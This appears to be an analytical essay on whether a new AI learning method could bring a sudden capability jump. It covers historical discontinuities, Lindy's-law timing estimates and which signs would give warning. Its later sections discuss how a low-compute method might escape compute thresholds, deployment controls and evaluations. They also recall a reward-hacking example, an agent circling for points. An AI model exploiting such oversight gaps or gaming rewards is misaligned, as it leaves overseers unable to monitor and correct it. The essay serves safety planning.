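A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before it releases much energy, and the United States later built a weapon with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that what matters is a bomb's power per unit of weight and whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump more to the energy gap than to the chain reaction.

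The counterpart in AI would be a learning method that learns far more from each example than existing methods do and doesn't work at all below some minimum size. People learn language from much less text than AI models do, and some abilities require a transformer to have a minimum number of layers, so neither part is absurd. Physics fixes the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, but nobody has shown that learning methods have a similar gap with nothing in between. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew gradually with compute.

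Researchers can also test a learning method cheaply on a small model, and even a poor version usually learns something. Half a critical mass, by contrast, produces no nuclear explosion. The comparison with nuclear weapons is unconvincing without a reason to think that a weak version of the missing idea would be useless.

### Flight and hidden progress

Liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Between 1841 and 1909 their record rose from about 11 to 26 knots, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate, that gain of 80 knots would have taken 361 years. Ten years had passed since the liners' last record, so the flight jumped 351 years ahead of their trend.

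Airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years by 1919, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until a plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If that plane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, and later planes would have widened the lead gradually.

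The first intercontinental missile had a similar effect. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a minimum speed of about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane that had made the trip.

Progress in AI could stay hidden below a threshold in the same way. Suppose an AI works fifty times as fast as an engineer but loses track of any project after an hour. It can't finish a project that takes an engineer a month, so a human still holds the record for the fastest completion. Once the AI can keep track for long enough to finish, the record falls from a month to about half a day, even if the AI has improved steadily.

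AI Impacts discusses a related argument that uneven skills could cause sudden jumps. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could suddenly improve. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one type of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also work alongside a new technology before it can replace them. For instance, an engineer could take over when the AI loses track. Combining the old and new methods was harder with early planes, since the first flight across the Atlantic in stages took more than ten days.

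The example also does little to support the argument from a generalization gap. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, and airplanes themselves had not suddenly improved. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. If AI crossed a similar threshold, the effect could be sudden even without a new idea or a difference in kind.

Byrnes's brain-like method would likewise improve for years without setting records. Overtaking language models would bring a jump, and not just a change in the rate of progress, only if the method needed some particular ability before its other strengths counted, just as the planes needed a minimum range.

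### Superconductors and a faster rate

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Researchers then found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 physicists developed a successful theory of superconductivity, which they thought ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

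In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The discovery shocked theorists, but it raised the record by only 26 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the earlier trend was too uneven for the jump to count as robust. The following year, a related ceramic raised the record by about 58 kelvin, to over 90, which equals 140 years of progress. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times the old one.

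Of the three cases, this one is the closest to the missing idea in machine learning. Established theory pointed away from the discovery, and the first material of the new kind was less impressive than the next. Reasoning models followed a milder version of this pattern. Scores on Epoch AI's index jumped by perhaps a year or two's worth of earlier progress, then rose more than twice as fast as before.

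However, a ceramic's superconducting temperature is a property of the material, so researchers can measure the full benefit as soon as they have a good sample. With a new learning method, developers first have to train a model, and they may need years to tune the method and build suitable hardware. The superconductor record also depends on a single property, so one exceptional material is enough to break it, whereas general AI has to do well at a very wide range of tasks.

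Faster progress after a jump was common in the survey. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old pace.

The rate of progress can also change without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-powered cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour per year to rising by 164. But the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the trend across all records.

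### AlexNet and computer chess

The survey includes two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that drew wide attention to deep learning, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, mislabeling 16.4 percent of the pictures. In the two previous contests, every team mislabeled at least 25 percent.

The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how error is measured. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three years of progress in the error rate, four in the logarithm of the error rate, and six in its reciprocal. The last two measures are probably better, since cutting errors from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than cutting them from 2 to 1 percent. All three figures are uncertain because the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

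AlexNet is a useful test of how large a jump an old design can produce once computing power and data have grown. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* dates LeNet, an earlier network of the same general type, to 1998. AlexNet's developers had far more computing power and many more labeled pictures, but even after fourteen years of growth in both, the design brought at most about six years of progress at once.

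Progress in chess was smoother still. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which runs games between programs on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the largest jump equaled four years of progress at the previous rate and came in 2008. (AI Impacts elsewhere dates it to 2007 and puts it at slightly more than five years.) Part of the jump came from faster computers, which the association had begun using for some programs at about the same time that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

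Chess programs had been improving fairly steadily for decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although the victory seemed like a sudden breakthrough. But two narrow skills are a small sample, and neither trend measures how well a system learns something unfamiliar.

### Why competition may prevent jumps

Most of the survey's jumps were in measures that few people were trying to maximize. Sixteen of the trends AI Impacts studied measured features of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city.

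Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests why progress might be smoother on more valuable measures. If many possible projects get a little cheaper every year, and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth the cost, then a project that would be a great bargain this year was probably already a good one last year, and someone has done it. She also suggests that people search harder for improvements in things they care about, and find many small ones.

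Suppose a project is worth $100 million and its cost falls by a fifth each year, from $150 million to $120 million and then $96 million. Someone will carry it out in the third year for a small profit. It would come to be worth about five times its cost only if everyone ignored it for seven more years. Competition makes such a delay less likely, because any company that waits may lose the profit to a rival.

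Nuclear weapons fit the pattern in one respect, since early bombs brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The marginal cost of an early bomb was about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the rest of a conventional bomb.

Grace doesn't think her explanation fits the history of nuclear weapons, though. Nobody had considered them earlier and decided they were too expensive. Physicists mostly began to think they were possible around 1939, and the United States soon spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on them. Competition can't make people use an idea they don't have, and step 4 concerns that kind of idea.

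The argument is stronger for improvements to methods that AI companies already know about. These companies compete to sell general ability, so they have every reason to use a known improvement as soon as it is profitable. They may have less reason to look for a way for AI to learn from very few examples while they can still buy or generate more data.

### Missing measures and overlooked ideas

Someone could object that general intelligence is too new for any earlier trend to be relevant. A new technology can start high on some measures. The first airplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide, with no tiny ones before it. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also improve something people already measure, such as how well a system can turn resources into profit. This reply works for detecting a jump after it happens, but it is less helpful for predicting one, because an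 earlier trend in profits may contain no sign of the new ability. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes the related objection that we can't tell from a trend line, even a reliable one, how high it must go before something important happens.

Good ideas can also stay undiscovered for decades, even in a field with many competitors. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Better software could have replaced a lot of hardware, but nobody knew how to write it. Chess ratings still rose smoothly, because programmers found the improvements a few at a time. This example supports the idea of an overhang but counts against step 4.

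Whether a technology jumped can even depend on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a fast ship took about nine days to cross. That made the cable a 2,085-year jump for short messages, but the ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI has the same problem, as o3's contrasting results on ARC-AGI-1 and Epoch AI's index showed. A measure used to test step 5 should cover many kinds of work and include unfamiliar tasks.

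### Smaller jumps would still matter

The survey is a good reason to doubt that a new idea will bring a century of progress on such a measure at once, unless someone can point to a specific mechanism like critical mass. I would not treat the 2 percent figure as a forecast for AI, but expecting a jump that large requires much better evidence than a generalization gap.

However, step 5 doesn't require a jump that large. AI has recently progressed so fast that even three years of progress at once would be enormous. At 14 points a year, it would add 42 points to Epoch AI's index, more than the 36 points the top score gained between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

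AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, so its survey provides little evidence about how often jumps of about three years happen. The few AI cases are more informative, and they suggest that jumps of one to six years are possible when a new method arrives. The survey should make someone who was confident of a century-sized jump much less confident, but it gives someone who expects a jump of a few years little reason to change their mind.

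## How much warning a new idea would give

A jump worth a few years of progress would be easier to handle if people had warning. If the first three steps of the argument are right, general AI has to wait for a new idea. Many people conclude that it must be a long way off, but the writer Scott Alexander thinks the wait could be short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he says the new method will probably take over where language models stall and then improve at the same rate.

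### Estimating the wait

Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that if something has lasted T years, it should last about T more. He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which makes them 9 and 16 years old.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a method leads its field for L years in total, and we happen to look at a random moment in that period. The share of the period that has already passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor comes within the next t years if L is no more than T + t, which means that the share already passed is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is

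P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

P reaches 25 percent when t is a third of T, which gives 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning.

| Years from now | Chance of a successor to the transformer | Chance of a successor to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 27 | 75% | 63% |

Alexander therefore says that someone who thinks general AI needs an idea as big as either of these should put the chance of finding it within three to five years at 25 percent. Many people expect language models alone to lead to general AI in about the same time.

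The formula contains no information about AI, and its answer depends heavily on which idea you apply it to. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multilayer network of 1967 and the test-time reasoning of 2024. The formula gives a 25 percent chance of a replacement within about 20 years if applied to the first, and within eight months if applied to the second. He calls the rule a useful upper bound on the wait, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will soon add to them. But the bound doesn't rule out much, since the same formula gives a 25 percent chance that nobody replaces the transformer for another 27 years.

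A successor to the transformer might also not be the missing idea. If half of such successors would lead to general AI, the chance within three years falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and it falls further if two ideas are missing. The calculation is still a fair reply to anyone sure that a new idea means a long wait, because that confidence has no better basis than the calculation does.

### Where the new method would start

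Alexander's second argument is that a new idea would restart stalled progress without causing a jump. In his view, new methods have mattered in the past because they let developers keep scaling after an old method stopped turning extra compute into better results. Language models still improve with scale, so the large laboratories have little reason to risk a switch. If the models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals that already exist. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, and an outsider would see only a pause.

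Alexander also thinks the new method would mature quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of those years scaling up, and they now have the compute. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the pace of progress won't change. If a laboratory can give a new method all its compute within months, the method could far surpass the old one in that time, which is how an overhang produces a jump. His forecast fits a laboratory that switches as soon as the two methods are level, but a jump is more likely if the laboratory waits because its language models are still selling well.

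### Who is looking

Many people outside the large laboratories are searching for new ideas. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 research startups founded over two years, which have raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

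LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product within three months, as an ordinary startup might. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reported that it had a dozen researchers at the time. The company had no results yet, but LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* points to VL-JEPA, a model that LeCun and some of his future colleagues published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images and needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That saving is useful but far short of several years of progress. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late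 May supported the theory behind his design and showed that current models remain brittle.

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has more money and is far more secretive. Singh puts its funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that the company expects the Nvidia deal to multiply its compute by ten within twelve months. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* notes that the public doesn't know what architecture the company is working on, how it trains its system, or how far along it is. If Sutskever's principle works, outsiders may not learn of it until he decides to tell them.

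Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several other attempts. David Silver, who led AlphaZero, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns only from its own experience. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for world models. Unreasonable Labs has only $13.5 million and combines language models with symbolic reasoning. Its main demonstration was a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem.

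Two more startups are working directly on sample efficiency. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million and thinks people learn with between 100,000 and a million times less data than current models. Core Automation, which was seeking up to $1 billion in January, wants to build models that need a hundredth of today's data and keep learning after training. Chollet founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to pursue the guided program search he has long recommended.

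The large laboratories are also looking for new ideas. According to the publication Transformer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

With this much money behind the search, an idea that researchers can test cheaply is less likely to go undiscovered for a decade, which reduces the largest possible jump. But the search has become harder for outsiders to follow. Google published the transformer in 2017, while a startup whose value rests on a secret method has good reason not to publish it.

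### Would AI systems find it first?

AI systems might find the idea before people do. It could then be one of many advances in a trend that was already speeding up, and progress would be fast but continuous, without a sudden jump.

The laboratories report rapid growth in automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

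Newer statements go further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes a warning that Anthropic added in the autumn to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The warning says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that AI could drive advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Both statements are forecasts, and the S-1 is weak evidence that the acceleration has begun, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to mention anything that might happen.

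Other evidence points the other way. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Finding a new way for machines to learn probably depends more on the judgment those agents lacked than on engineering. The top score on Epoch AI's index has also risen at a steady rate of roughly 14 points a year since late 2024, even though AI was doing more of the research by the end of that period. Progress may have been getting harder at the same time, in which case AI's help would have kept the pace from falling.

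Byrnes doesn't expect language models to find the idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares them to the programming library PyTorch, to Google and to online paper archives, all of which help researchers without doing the research. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

Even as tools, though, language models could shorten the final stretch to superintelligence. If coding agents let each person do the work of five, the two years Byrnes allows a team of 15 would shrink to less than five months, provided the team didn't have to wait for experiments.

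Faster research would also make a jump look smaller, because the trend around it would be steeper. But it wouldn't give anyone more time, because the same gain in capability would come sooner.

### What people would see

General AI could arrive through scaling alone, through a new method that starts weak and improves over several years, or through a new method that needs little compute and becomes powerful suddenly.

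| | Smooth scaling | New method that starts weak | Sudden low-compute method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Top scores rise on most tests | Top scores reveal nothing until the new method overtakes the old one | Little, then very high scores |
| Revenue | Grows with each generation | Small, from a few special uses | Perhaps none |
| Deployment | New versions every few months | Demonstrations, then narrow products | Perhaps none |
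| Compute | Ever larger data centers | Larger orders as developers scale it up | No unusual purchases |
| Likely warning | Years | Months to a few years | Two years at most, by Byrnes's estimate |

With smooth scaling, the public would already be using a slightly worse system when each better one arrived. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at once but has little effect because each copy replaces a player that was almost as good. Developers could copy the first general AI just as easily, but copying alone would not cause a sudden change if millions of nearly general systems were already at work.

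Staged release, in which a developer gives a new system to a few users before everyone else, works best on this path because the problems of one version are a good guide to those of the next. Limits on compute are also useful, since nobody can build the leading system without a huge data center. Pachocki has also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior, with perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a language model's loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, and lower is better.

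Perplexity would be a poor warning sign for a new method, because a system that learns by acting in the world might be very capable and still predict text badly, or not predict it at all. The warning would have to come from the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal.

### A new method that starts weak

World models seem to be at this stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the startup Odyssey, told Transformer that general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Google's Genie 3 can generate an interactive scene from a text description, but an AI agent can explore it for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. Nearly four years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. World models could improve faster because the compute already exists, but developers still need to collect the data. Startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.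 A sudden rise in spending on such recordings would be an early sign that a developer thinks its method is ready to scale.

To get a warning from tests, people would have to track the new method separately from the best AI. Suppose the new method trails language models by 30 points on a test of unfamiliar tasks, then by 22 points four months later and by 14 four months after that. At this rate it would take the lead in another eight months.

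A program's cost can be more informative than its score. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a purely symbolic program that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below the 90.4 percent that Claude Opus 5 had already scored. But the program costs $0.000035 per puzzle, which Case and Danger say is over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 competition entries with similar scores. When they combined it with the winning neural network of 2025, which had scored 24 percent, the combination scored 31.53 percent.

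Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a similar example, a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after a little over four hours of training and testing on one H100 chip. At full speed, the chip could have done about 1.5×10^19 operations in that time, less than a millionth of the number it took to train GPT-4. But the model only does ARC puzzles, and it solved just 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Surprising results from little compute are fairly common and most don't lead to larger advances, so treating each one as a warning would raise many false alarms. A better sign would be a single method that used little compute and did well on several unrelated tests without being redesigned for each.

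Staged release would still help on this path, as long as developers release the weak versions. Compute limits would help once the method needed large data centers. Safety techniques designed for language models might not work on the new method. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, an AI steering a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. If the new method learns this way, developers may have to solve some problems again that they thought they had under control.

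### A sudden method that needs little compute

Byrnes expects the least warning, because he thinks the new method will stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone will deploy the early versions, even inside the company that makes them. In his view, training would cost so little that developers wouldn't need revenue from those versions, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers.

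If Byrnes is right, most current plans would fail. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI is about 500 times lower. A commenter on his essay estimated that one human lifetime of computation would cost about $200,000. At that price, Flapping Airplanes could pay for 900 training runs with the money it has raised. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system once the method was known. Knowing where all the large data centers are would then help only marginally, and he considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who publish papers about toy models.

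Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes transparency, independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous deployments. The authority to block deployments would come too late if the dangerous system appeared before any deployment. Evaluation would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test of some dangerous skill one week and learn that skill the next.

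Public pressure might even help researchers working on alternatives to language models. Byrnes points out that campaigns against AI mostly target language models, and that these researchers often describe their own systems as more controllable, robust or interpretable. He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that regulators will believe them.

Some researchers hope that weaker, well-behaved AI systems could protect the world against a stronger one. Christiano has suggested that they could use up the opportunities a dangerous AI would exploit, for instance by securing computers it might otherwise hack. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities the weaker systems had missed, even if those systems had been in use for five years. He also doubts that the new kind of AI could help with safety research in time. He thinks that once it was good enough to contribute,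 building superintelligence would be the easier task.

These conclusions depend on Byrnes's low compute estimate. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be far less efficient, the first one might need as much compute as GPT-4. It would then exceed the EU threshold, and only well-funded companies could train it. Compute limits would cover that first version but become less effective as developers made the method more efficient.

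If only one developer found the method, it could also choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks a group with a clear lead and excellent secrecy could use that lead for testing, which might gain a few months. But that secrecy would leave everyone else without warning.

Preparation is the only measure that would still be useful in Byrnes's scenario, and it would also help on the other two paths. Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, hoping to show developers how to give a brain-like AI decent motives. Before anyone knows what the method is, researchers could also design isolated environments for testing systems that keep learning, and laboratories could decide whom to tell and which experiments to stop if a small model suddenly did something that no small model should be able to do.
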